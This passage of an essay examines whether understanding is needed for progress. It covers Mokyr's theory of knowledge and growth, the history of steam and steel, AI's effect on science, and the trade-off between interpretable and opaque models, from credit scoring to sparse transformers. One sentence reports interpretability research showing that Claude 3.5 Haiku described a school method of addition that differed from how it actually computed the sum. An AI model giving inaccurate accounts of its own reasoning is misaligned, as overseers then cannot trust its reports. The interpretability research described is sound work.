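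The experiment shows that a group can improve a device that its members understand poorly, but how far this applies to an economy is less clear. Derex and colleagues call their test conservative because real technologies involve many more variables than the wheel, so people would understand them even less. But extra variables also make it harder to improve something without understanding it. Ten weights, for example, could be arranged on the wheel in about 62 billion ways. The participants could also see an exact score about half a minute after releasing the wheel, while a manioc cook gets no such quick, exact feedback.

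The participants did have some understanding. They did better than guessing, and from early on they favoured arrangements with a promising balance. The sample was also too small to detect a rise in understanding of a quarter of a point per generation.

Two other features of the experiment matter more for growth. The theories were untested guesses that participants made in a session of about twenty minutes, and the failure of bad theories to help is little evidence about good ones. The wheel also had a maximum speed. By the fifth person the chains had closed about 70 per cent of the gap to it, so later participants would have had little left to gain. The rules didn't let anyone oil the axle or build a different kind of wheel, and growth that lasts for centuries depends on changes like those.

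### Why lasting growth began late

Mokyr (2003), in *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, uses a calculation to show that modern growth must be recent. British income per person was about $4,100 in 1890, measured in 1990 dollars, and then grew by an average of 1.4 per cent a year. If it had grown that fast for the previous 300 years, it would have been $61 in 1590, which is absurdly low. Yet medieval Europeans had invented spectacles and the mechanical clock. The Nobel Prize Committee's *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025) also distinguishes innovation, which is ancient, from sustained growth driven by innovation, which the advanced countries have had for about two centuries.

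Mokyr's explanation begins with two kinds of useful knowledge. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions for making or doing something, like a recipe. Propositional knowledge is knowledge about nature, and the part that supports a technique is that technique's epistemic base. The base can be so narrow that people know only that the technique works. Mokyr describes the world before 1750 as one of "iron-making without metallurgy, farming without soil science" and medicine without microbiology.

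Joel Mokyr's *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) argues that techniques soon run into diminishing returns when little is known about why they work. Without that knowledge, people can't tell which changes are worth trying, or whether a process will still work with a different raw material. They may also waste years attempting the impossible. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a popular account of the award, gives the examples of building perpetual motion machines and making gold by alchemy.

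Trial and error has diminishing returns. Suppose the quality of each new variant of a technique is a random draw from a bell curve, and people keep the best one. After 10 tries, the best will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. After 100 tries it will be 2.5, after 1,000 it will be 3.2, and after 10,000 it will be 3.9. Each tenfold increase in effort adds less than the one before. Craft traditions do better because each generation starts from the best version so far, but they also slow down as a design approaches its limit. Knowing why a technique works can help people find a different design with a higher limit.

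Economies can also grow through trade and better institutions, which Mokyr credits with most of the growth before 1750. But in *The Past and Future of Innovation*, the slides for his Nobel lecture, Mokyr (2025) argues that both meet diminishing returns, as does investment in more capital. If so, the gains Hayek described from making better use of what people already know will run out unless people keep learning new things.

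In Mokyr's account, feedback between the two kinds of knowledge keeps progress going. Science improves techniques, including instruments that make new science possible. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister corrected distortions in microscope lenses that had blurred cells and bacteria. Biologists could then see both clearly, and medicine benefited enormously. In the twentieth century, X-ray crystallography helped reveal the structure of DNA, and it has led to more than 20 Nobel prizes.

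### Pumps, steam and steel

Steam power shows how an explanation can open up a new technology. By the 1630s, workmen knew that a suction pump would not raise water more than about ten metres. A pump-maker who didn't know why could have spent a lifetime on tighter seals. In 1643 Evangelista Torricelli worked out that a pump doesn't pull water up. It removes the air above the water in the pipe, and the atmosphere pressing on the water outside pushes it up. The column stops rising when its own pressure equals that of the atmosphere, at a height of

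*h* = *p* / (*ρg*),

where *p* is atmospheric pressure, *ρ* the density of the liquid and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With *p* at about 101,000 pascals, *ρ* at 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre and *g* at 9.8 metres per second squared, water stops at 10.3 metres. No seal can change that. Mercury is 13.6 times as dense, so it should stop at about 76 centimetres, and it does.

The explanation also pointed to a source of power, because an atmosphere that can push water up a pipe can push a piston into an empty cylinder. Otto von Guericke built a vacuum pump, and Denis Papin later made a model steam engine. In Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere drove the piston down into the partial vacuum. The maximum force is the atmospheric pressure times the area of the piston. Newcomen's cylinder was about 53 centimetres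 across, so the maximum was roughly 22,600 newtons, the weight of 2.3 tonnes. Anyone who knows the formula can work out that doubling the cylinder's width would quadruple the maximum force.

But practical people achieved a lot without a full explanation. Miners had already got past the ten-metre limit by stacking pumps one above another. Newcomen was an ironmonger, and historians don't know how much he had heard about research on vacuums. In the 1770s John Smeaton nearly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's engine by changing one dimension at a time and recording the results. From the 1810s to the 1840s, engineers at the Cornish mines roughly tripled the work they got from a bushel of coal, helped by a monthly report that let them compare engines. Physicists didn't settle the basic theory of heat engines until around 1850. Smeaton and the Cornish engineers got much further by measuring carefully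 than they would have through random trials.

Steel is a better example for Mokyr. In 1856 Henry Bessemer announced that blowing air through molten pig iron would turn it into steel, because oxygen burns off the carbon. Many of the ironmakers who bought licences then got brittle metal. Bessemer had happened to use iron low in phosphorus, without knowing that this mattered. Once chemists had identified phosphorus as the problem, Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist found a furnace lining that removed it, and by 1880 steelmakers could use previously unusable ores from much of continental Europe.

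Knowing why a practice works can also speed up its adoption. The Nobel Prize account gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, who found in the nineteenth century that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands. He couldn't explain why, and the account suggests that doctors might have accepted his advice sooner if he could have proved that washing killed dangerous bacteria.

### What historians dispute

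Many historians doubt that science had much to do with the Industrial Revolution. The early cotton machines owed more to mechanical ingenuity than to physics. Robert Allen argued in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that Britain's high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent machines that saved labour and burned fuel. That would explain why the British invented more, without assuming that they understood nature better.

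Mokyr himself gives craftsmen a large role. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2023), which he wrote with Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda, reports that the English counties that industrialised most had started with low wages and many mechanically skilled workers, and that literacy explained little of the difference between counties. This counts against Allen's emphasis on high wages, but it also suggests that practical skill mattered more than the ability to explain why things worked.

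Mokyr's defence is that his theory concerns what happened after the cotton machines of the 1770s. He writes that without the Enlightenment, the Industrial Revolution could not have turned into the sustained growth of the nineteenth century. Evidence about those machines therefore doesn't refute him. To do that, someone would have to show that growth would have continued without science, and no experiment can test that.

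Comparisons between places come closest to a test. Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer (2015) counted mid-eighteenth-century subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*, the French compendium of science and crafts. Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster once French industrialisation began, but not before. This supports Mokyr, although the subscribers may have been enterprising in other ways that the data don't capture. Koschnick (2025), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, notes that nobody had directly tested the feedback loop, and tries to do so by estimating how each kind of knowledge spilled over into innovation in England between 1600 and 1800.

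The definitions of propositional knowledge also conflict. In the popular Nobel account, it shows why something works. But Mokyr counts any regularity in nature, and in a footnote to his 2003 paper he includes the list of techniques that work. By that standard the manioc cook has propositional knowledge, because she knows that her recipe produces safe food. The broader the definition, the easier it is to find such knowledge behind any successful economy, and the less we learn from the theory about explanations in particular. The conflict also makes Smeaton hard to classify, because he knew precisely how changes in each dimension affected his engine but had no correct theory of heat.

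More understanding does not guarantee faster progress either. In his slides, Mokyr cites Eroom's Law as evidence for the pessimists. This is the finding by Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, even though biologists learned an enormous amount about disease over those decades. Scannell and colleagues blamed stricter regulators and competition from good existing drugs, among other things, but they also suspected that companies had put too much faith in molecular biology and neglected testing on animals and patients. Mokyr's reply to pessimism in general is that science builds taller ladders, so fruit once out of reach becomes easy to pick. That may be true of technology as a whole even if it has not been true of drugs.

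### Intellectual debt

In 2019 Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, used the term "intellectual debt" for what people incur when they adopt something that works before they can explain why. One of his examples was modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, though according to its leaflet nobody knows how. Doctors have long used drugs they can't fully explain, including anaesthetics, because trials can establish that a drug is safe and effective without showing how it works.

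Zittrain's main concern was that intellectual debts interact. Testing 20 unexplained drugs individually takes 20 trials, but testing every pair takes 190, and some patients take five or six drugs at once. A pharmacologist who knows how the drugs work can narrow the search, for instance to pairs that the same liver enzyme breaks down. Zittrain expected machine learning to increase intellectual debt faster than before, because models produce answers without theories and one model's output may become another's input. He also worried that funding would shift from basic science to prediction, leaving fewer people to work out why things work.

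The metaphor of intellectual debt is useful but imprecise. A borrower knows how much he owes and when he must repay it. An unexplained technique may work until people replace it with something better, in which case they never need the explanation. The missing explanation matters when circumstances change and the technique fails, as Bessemer's licensees discovered when they used a different iron. Nobody can quantify that harm in advance, so people can use the metaphor to identify the risk but not to decide how much of it to accept.

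### Whether AI predictions speed up science

Leading AI developers expect their systems to speed up science greatly. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, by Blekhman, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. It also quotes Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes. Hassabis likens AlphaFold to "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". Blekhman doubts that the gains will come soon, and compares the situation to the productivity paradox, in which firms bought computers for years before economic statistics showed much benefit.

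Mokyr sides with the optimists. In his lecture, he calls AI a "fabulous RA" (research assistant) and mentions a Google DeepMind system that identified 2.2 million new crystal structures. He also values explanations highly. These views are consistent if AI shows people things that they then explain, as Lister's microscope did, but not if scientists accept its predictions and stop looking for explanations.

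In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor fear that AI may slow scientific progress. They write that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, on the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. Producing papers faster won't help if a shortage of papers isn't the obstacle. They compare it to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the jam.

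Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about understanding on the old astronomy that put the Earth at the centre. Whenever a planet strayed from its predicted path, astronomers could make the predictions accurate again by adding an epicycle, a small circle on top of the main orbit. The model with the Sun at the centre was no more accurate at first. Astronomers adopted it, they say, because it explained the motions more simply. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could produce the equivalent of epicycles in many fields and so keep wrong theories in use for longer. They cite an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a model on 10 million planetary orbits. It predicted orbits very well but did not learn the law of gravity behind them.

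The history doesn't entirely support them. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre and still needed epicycles. Johannes Kepler gave up circular orbits because his best circular model missed some positions of Mars by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the Moon. That small error in prediction led to a better theory. A very accurate AI model could expose such errors too, as opaque models can in economics.

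Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the mathematician William Thurston's account of what happened after he proved the most important theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. His papers were hard to follow, and the credit for the big results had already been taken. Graduate students left the field, although plenty of interesting questions remained. If AI solves a field's famous problems without helping anyone understand them, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to leave that field too. Thurston's account is one man's recollection, but the incentive behind it is real, since mathematicians earn credit for proving theorems and very little for explaining them.

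The statistical evidence so far is indirect. A study of six fields by Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI were more likely to solve known problems within existing approaches than to raise new ones. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* lists the version published in *Nature* in 2026, under a title stating that AI tools "expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus". The finding could mean that AI narrows research, or that researchers in established, data-rich areas find AI easier to use. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* cites a study of more than 2,000 college admissions essays, in which each extra human-written essay added more new ideas to the pool than each extra AI-written one, though admissions essays are a poor guide to research papers.

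Errors are a more immediate problem. Narayanan and Kapoor report that mistakes in the use of machine learning have affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A scientist who understands a phenomenon may notice that a result is implausible, but someone who has only a prediction must rely on checks, which fail if, for example, information about the answers has leaked into the model's training data.

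A reader of their essay objected that it concerned AI much like the language models of July 2025, whereas the developers' forecasts were about future systems. Later events partly support this objection. Walker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* describes amateurs who used AI in early 2026 to make progress on long-standing mathematical problems. He also reports that GPT-5.2 spotted a pattern in the scattering of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which physicists had studied for 40 years. Physicists can write down and check such a pattern even if they don't understand the model that found it. Results like this add to what people understand, which fits Mokyr's feedback loop. The worry about epicycles applies to AI that only predicts, such as a model that forecasts which molecules will bind without explaining why.

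### Which senses of "necessary" the evidence supports

The manioc and wheel examples support the mildest claim, that people often have to use things before they understand them. A participant with five tries and twenty minutes could copy and adjust the previous wheel much faster than work out its mechanics. But a physicist could have calculated the best arrangement, so it was technically possible to make a fast wheel and understand why it was fast.

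Hayek does argue for technical necessity, since no single mind could gather all the facts that prices reflect. But his argument doesn't cover machines that even their engineers can't explain. Kelly needs it to, and his examples don't show that an adaptable machine must be one that nobody understands.

Mokyr accepts that people often use a technique before they understand it, so his evidence doesn't contradict the examples of manioc and the wheel. In his account, a technique that nobody can explain may raise output once, but growth slows unless people later explain enough of the important techniques. A lasting lack of understanding would then hold growth back, even if a temporary one were unavoidable. This claim is about whole economies, so many individual techniques could still work well without anyone ever explaining them.

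Competition may lead scientists who need publications to get a job to rely on an AI model they can't explain, even if their field would learn more from slower work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore look to universities, journals and funders, which could reward new theories and stop counting papers. If they are right, science could gain understanding without slowing down, but they haven't shown this. Nor has Mokyr measured how much growth depends on explanations. To measure it, researchers would need to follow similar techniques over several decades and compare how fast each improved before and after someone explained it.

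## Whether systems people can understand perform worse

A firm choosing between two systems usually cares more about how well each works now than about what a later inventor might learn from it. If opaque systems reliably work better, most firms will choose them, and anyone who insists on systems people can understand will give up some output. Whether opaque systems work better depends a good deal on the task.

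### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

The statistician Leo Breiman made the best-known case that systems people can understand perform worse. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described two cultures among people who work with data. Most statisticians assumed that a fairly simple process had produced their data, and tried to estimate it. A newer community, mostly young computer scientists, treated the process as unknown and looked for any algorithm that predicted well. Breiman sided with the computer scientists. He had recently developed the random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that anyone can follow, but a forest may have a hundred trees, too many for a person to follow at once. In his tests, replacing a single tree with a forest cut the error rate on handwritten digits from about 17 per cent to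 6, but on a set of diabetes records only from about 25 per cent to 24. He concluded that simplicity and accuracy conflict.

In one sense he was certainly right. Let *L*(*f*) be the error of a model *f* on some set of data, *F* the set of all models, and *S* the legible ones among them. Then

min *L*(*f*) over *S* ≥ min *L*(*f*) over *F*,

because nobody can find a better model by looking in fewer places. But the gap may be tiny or zero, and the inequality holds only while the data stay the same.

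Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, relied on both of these limits in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. She was writing mainly about decisions with serious consequences and data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of missed payments. In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a model people could understand, and won one of the prizes. She reports that the black boxes were no more accurate.

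Her more famous example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that draws on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS found three rules that predicted arrests in Broward County, Florida, about as well. The rules predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. A longer questionnaire is also more likely to contain a mistake. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of answers, independently of one another, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

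COMPAS is a poor test of whether inscrutable systems perform better, though. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it instead of keeping it secret. It is also not very accurate. Dressel and Farid found in 2018 that its predictions were correct for roughly 65 per cent of defendants, and that a model using only age and previous convictions did about as well. The fact that three rules can match COMPAS therefore doesn't show that they could match a more accurate system.

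Rudin's work on New York's power grid is relevant to the other limit, that the data stay the same. She and her colleagues predicted electrical failures from repair notes, inspection reports and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more by reading a model's results, finding mistakes in the records or in their own assumptions, and starting again. Their most accurate models were simple ones built this way. Most machine learning contests use fixed data, so they don't measure this advantage of models people can understand.

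Rudin wrote that in her work in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. But she is unusually good at building models people can understand. An ordinary company without that skill may find a larger performance gap between such models and black boxes.

### Why a simple model is often nearly as good

Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data with almost equal accuracy. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses describe the same crimes differently. He used it to argue against traditional statisticians, who could not tell which of these models had generated their data. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) uses it to argue against Breiman's own claim about simplicity, since some of the many good models may be simple.

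The set of near-best models is

*R*(*ε*) = {*f* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *ε*},

where *f*\* is the model with the lowest error and *ε* is how much extra error the user will tolerate. If the best model is wrong in 30 per cent of cases and *ε* is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong in 31 per cent or fewer.

A rough calculation shows why the size of this set matters. If a share *p* of all models is near-best, and *N* simple models are scattered at random among all models, the chance that at least one simple model is near-best is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 5,000 simple models, that chance is over 99 per cent if *p* is one in a thousand, but about 0.5 per cent if *p* is one in a million.

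Simple models are not scattered at random, and all of them may lack something the job requires. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, therefore assume that simple models can closely approximate complex ones. If every complex model has a simple neighbour that behaves almost identically, a near-best set large enough to include a whole neighbourhood must include a simple model. They also ran experiments on 52 public datasets, allowing deeper decision trees or more elaborate equations at each step. In all 52, the lowest error fell at first and then levelled off, while the near-best models became a shrinking share of those available. After the error levelled off, extra complexity added more models to search through but hardly any accuracy.

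Semenova, Chen and colleagues say in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) that large sets of near-best models are common for data tables in criminal justice, health care, lending and education. They attribute this partly to noise. For example, whether someone repays a loan depends on illnesses and job losses that application forms don't record. A complex model that closely fits past data is then mostly fitting chance events, so analysts who test their models on new data tend to choose simpler kinds of model. Among those simpler kinds, a larger share of the possible models is near-best.

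An analyst can check cheaply whether a search for a simple model is worthwhile. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several unrelated methods, such as a neural network, a random forest and logistic regression. If they do about equally well, the near-best set is probably large. Finding the simple model can still be hard. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules).

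With *λ* at 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, but it uses theorems to rule out most of them and solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

A model that is nearly as good as the best can still do noticeably more harm. An extra percentage point of error over ten million loan decisions is 100,000 more mistakes. Models with close to the best accuracy also disagree about individuals. Two models that are each wrong in 31 per cent of yes-or-no cases could give different answers in up to 62 per cent of them, so the choice between them matters a lot to applicants even when the lender is indifferent.

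### Pictures and words

Unlike a column in a credit file, a pixel means nothing by itself. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high consists of 150,528 numbers, and all of them may change if the cat in it moves slightly to the left. For years researchers designed features by hand, such as detectors for edges and corners. In 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues entered a neural network that learned its own features in the ImageNet contest, where a program had five guesses at what each photograph showed. All five of the network's guesses were wrong for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. No hand-designed system has been competitive since. Learned systems also replaced hand-designed ones in language processing, as Benzon's history of the field shows.

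Rudin accepts that neural networks brought large gains in vision, but thinks people can make such networks more legible. One design identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of pictures from its training. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows, and it shows the user which parts it matched. Networks of this design were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. But only the last step of the reasoning is legible. A neural network still computes how similar the parts are, and the user can't see how.

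### 360,000 factors

Some of the strongest recent claims for complex models come from finance, even though share returns ought to suit simple ones, since the data are tabular and extremely noisy. These claims are among the results that impressed Cowen. *The dominance of large factor models in finance* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he writes with Alex Tabarrok, drew attention to one of them.

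A factor is a portfolio whose returns help explain those of many shares, for example one that buys shares in small companies and sells shares in large ones. Following Stephen Ross's arbitrage pricing theory of 1976, economists have mostly used a handful of factors. Didisheim, Ke and colleagues used 360,000 in *APT or “AIPT”?* (2025). They combined 130 known characteristics of companies, such as size and profitability, using random weights, and took the sine and cosine of each combination. Each result served as a new characteristic and defined a new factor, without any economic reason for choosing it.

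They judged models on months that came after the data used for training. One measure was the pricing error. A factor model implies a discount factor *M*, which is high when investors most value an extra dollar. If the model is right, the average of *M* times the return on any portfolio, over and above the safe interest rate, is zero. The pricing error combines the departures from zero across many portfolios:

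*D* = E[*MR*]′ E[*RR*′]⁻¹ E[*MR*],

where *R* lists the portfolios' returns. The figure Cowen reports is correct. The largest model had a pricing error 54.8 per cent lower than a well-known model with six factors, and 50.4 per cent lower than one with five. Its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the safe rate divided by volatility, was 3.7, against 0.8 and 1.2.

Textbooks warn against such models. Didisheim and colleagues trained theirs on 360 months at a time, which gave them a thousand factors for every month. A model like that can fit the past exactly, accidents included, and one might expect it to predict badly. The warning is soundest when the two numbers are about equal. With 360 factors and 360 months, usually only one set of coefficients fits exactly, and it may need enormous positive and negative values. With 360,000 factors, infinitely many sets fit, and the method can choose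 one with small coefficients, which makes for steadier predictions. The researchers also penalise large coefficients, so their estimate is

*λ* = (*zI* + *A*)⁻¹*m*,

where *m* holds the factors' average returns, *A* the average products of their returns, *I* is the identity matrix and *z* the strength of the penalty. When the penalty was weak, performance dropped sharply near 360 factors, then recovered and kept improving up to 360,000.

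Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) had named this idea in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, which is about predicting the stock market as a whole. The theory doesn't imply that complexity always helps. Extra factors help the model approximate the true relationship, but they also add more coefficients than the data can estimate precisely. Which effect is larger depends on how the factors vary. If a few of them account for most of the variation, adding more soon stops helping.

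The comparison with the six-factor model is a little unfair, because the large model used 130 characteristics and the six-factor model only a few. Didisheim and colleagues therefore gave both models the same five characteristics. The six-factor model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.74, and the large model had one between 1.93 and 2.50, depending on the penalty. Much of the large model's gain therefore didn't come from extra information.

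They also compressed the large model. Keeping only its five most important components cut the Sharpe ratio from 3.7 to about 1.3, while keeping 25 gave 2.9. This is not quite a test of legibility, since each component is itself a mixture of 360,000 factors. The five rival models don't provide one either, because they all combine a few factors linearly. The six-factor model can't represent, say, profitability mattering more in small companies than in large ones. A short decision tree can, and people can read it. The results show that flexible models beat rigid ones, but not how much of the advantage a flexible, legible model would have captured.

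An investor couldn't achieve a ratio anywhere near 3.7 either. Much of the performance comes from very small companies, whose shares are hard to trade. When only the roughly 400 largest American companies were included, the ratio was about 1.6, still well above the six-factor model's. Two of the four researchers have ties to AQR, an investment firm that might use such methods. Bryan Kelly works there and Semyon Malamud is a consultant.

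### What twelve thousand variables had learned

Critics have mostly focused on the earlier work on the stock market. Malamud, Kelly and Zhou turned 15 predictors, such as interest rates and dividend yields, into 12,000 variables and trained a model on just twelve months of data at a time. A strategy based on its forecasts seemed to hold shares at the right times and tended to sell them before recessions.

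Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what the model was doing. When a regression has more variables than observations, its forecast is always a weighted average of the past returns in its training data, here the last twelve. The weights depend on how closely conditions in each past month resemble conditions now. For variables of this type, the similarity of two months approaches

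*k* = exp(−*γ*²*d*²/2),

where *d* is the distance between the original predictors in the two months and *γ* is a constant that the researchers set at 2. At a distance of 0.5 the similarity is 0.61, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.14.

Interest rates and dividend yields change slowly, so the months most like the present are nearly always the most recent ones. The model therefore bought after the market had risen, a strategy investors call momentum. When the predictors became volatile, all the past months looked less similar, the weights shrank, and the model held fewer shares, which is why it sold before recessions. Nagel wrote a simple rule that gives recent months more weight and shrinks all the weights when the predictors are volatile. It took similar positions and performed about as well.

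He then tested whether the model had learned from its data that momentum was profitable. He altered the returns so that rises tended to precede falls, and the model still bought after rises and lost money. He also scrambled the predictors to remove most of their information about returns while leaving them changing slowly, and the model earned nearly as much as before. It would have followed momentum whatever the data contained, and momentum happened to pay in the period the researchers studied.

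Nagel's explanation made an opaque model understandable, but it also lowered the model's value, because an investor who had taken its record as evidence of learning would have been wrong. His argument applies only partly to the model with 360,000 factors, which compares thousands of companies as well as different months and draws its main results from thirty years of data at a time. Nagel grants that comparing companies may let a model learn from a shorter period, but he thinks several decades may still be too little for relationships this complicated.

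Nagel describes other objections. Jonathan Berk argued that investors could not have achieved the reported Sharpe ratios, because these ratios were averages over a thousand versions of the model with different random weights. Daniel Buncic found that extra complexity no longer helps if one averages the forecasts before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud replied that averaging many simple models produces a complex one, which is true and is how Breiman's forests work. Hasan Fallahgoul calculated that twelve months are too few to learn the kind of relationships the model is supposed to find.

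On present evidence, the best models of share returns are probably opaque, but nobody has measured how much better they perform than good models that people can understand. Even a large advantage would be only loosely connected to economic growth, because someone who prices shares better gains mostly at the expense of other investors. Better prices may also steer some capital to better companies.

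### Chess without search

Chess allows a cleaner comparison because the rules are fixed and programs can play each other thousands of times. Traditional programs search by working through possible moves and replies, then scoring the positions they reach. In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to play without searching. They had Stockfish 16, a leading program, score the possible moves in each position from ten million games, which produced about 15 billion examples. The largest network had 270 million parameters and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level there.

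The network had no explicit theory of chess, but it learned from Stockfish, a program that searches, and remained weaker than Stockfish. Its rating against other programs was only about 2,300. Stockfish's search is ordinary code that its programmers can explain. The strongest chess programs combine this kind of search with a neural network that scores positions, so only part of each program is opaque.

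Stockfish's history gives a better idea of how much performance a program loses by being legible. Until 2020 people wrote its scoring rules, which gave set values to features such as a passed pawn or an exposed king. Version 12 added a small neural network, and its developers announced that in matches against version 11 it typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. In 2024 they removed the hand-written rules. Yet version 11 could already beat any human player. A legible program is enough to beat the world champion, as IBM's Deep Blue showed in 1997, but it is no longer enough to beat the best other programs. Jobs that consist of outdoing rivals, as in trading or warfare, can require the last few per cent of performance, but most jobs don't.

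Researchers have since reduced the computing such networks need and begun to explain how they work. Monroe and Chalmers reported later in 2024 that a better way of representing the board matched DeepMind's network with about a thirtieth of the computing. Jenner and colleagues found that the network of another program, Leela Chess Zero, represented future moves. In positions with one clearly best line, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network with 92 per cent accuracy. A network that doesn't search may therefore do something like looking ahead internally. Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar ideas from DeepMind's AlphaZero and showed examples to four grandmasters, who then did better on similar positions. Four players are too few to establish much, but they did learn from an opaque system that was better than they were.

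### What a readable network costs

In most comparisons, the legible and opaque systems differ in so many ways that one can't tell how much legibility itself reduces performance. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating this effect. The OpenAI team trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights, the numbers that connect one part of a network to another, to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. An ordinary, dense network can spread one concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. A network with few connections has less room to do this.

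The researchers then set 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance, and called what remained a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, which showed that the model relied on it.

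The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, a component that copies information between positions in the text uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit decides whether a list ends with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would get very long lists wrong, because their length would dilute the average. The model did fail on them, as did dense models of similar ability. The circuit is legible in the sense used here, because people predicted a failure from the system's workings before they saw it.

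A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of the same capability, both to train and to run. If the dense model cost $1 million to train, the sparse one would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. One reason is that chips multiply full blocks of numbers very efficiently and gain little when most of the numbers are zero. The researchers expect to reduce the amount of computing needed, but doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models.

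The handicap can also be expressed as a delay. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued and applied equally to sparse models, a hundredfold handicap would put them about four and a half years behind, and a thousandfold handicap more than six and a half. The lag would be constant and would not slow growth unless the delay also held back later inventions. But nobody knows whether the handicap changes as models grow. The team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and their tasks were very easy. Each circuit they explained by hand took a researcher roughly a day.

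### Reading the networks people already use

If training legible networks is too expensive, researchers can try to explain dense ones instead. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and added connections that translated between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar experiment with colons at the ends of lines worked less well.

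Anthropic has had some success in understanding its production models. In 2025 its researchers replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable substitute and traced how it reached particular answers. The model added 36 and 59 using one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit. When it was asked how it had done the sum, its explanation was the method taught in school, carrying the one. But the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also explained only one answer at a time, which is much less than predicting what a model will do in general.

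*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one by one, far more than in a dense network trained in the usual way. It adds that most weights are zero and need no explanation, so a large share of all the weights is interpretable. That share overstates how much people have explained, because if 999 weights in a thousand are zero, 99.9 per cent of the network counts as interpretable even if nobody can explain the rest. People can also understand what each weight does without understanding what the weights do together. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) is part of related work that tries to find circuits by breaking weights down into simpler pieces.

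Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that trying to reverse-engineer networks piece by piece was misguided, because complex systems often can't be reduced to mechanisms a person can follow. They preferred to study broad patterns in a network's activity. In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a popular tool for identifying concepts in networks did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and decided to put less effort into the tool. These are reasons to doubt particular methods, but they don't show that the networks have no explanation.

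### A permanent trade-off or a falling price

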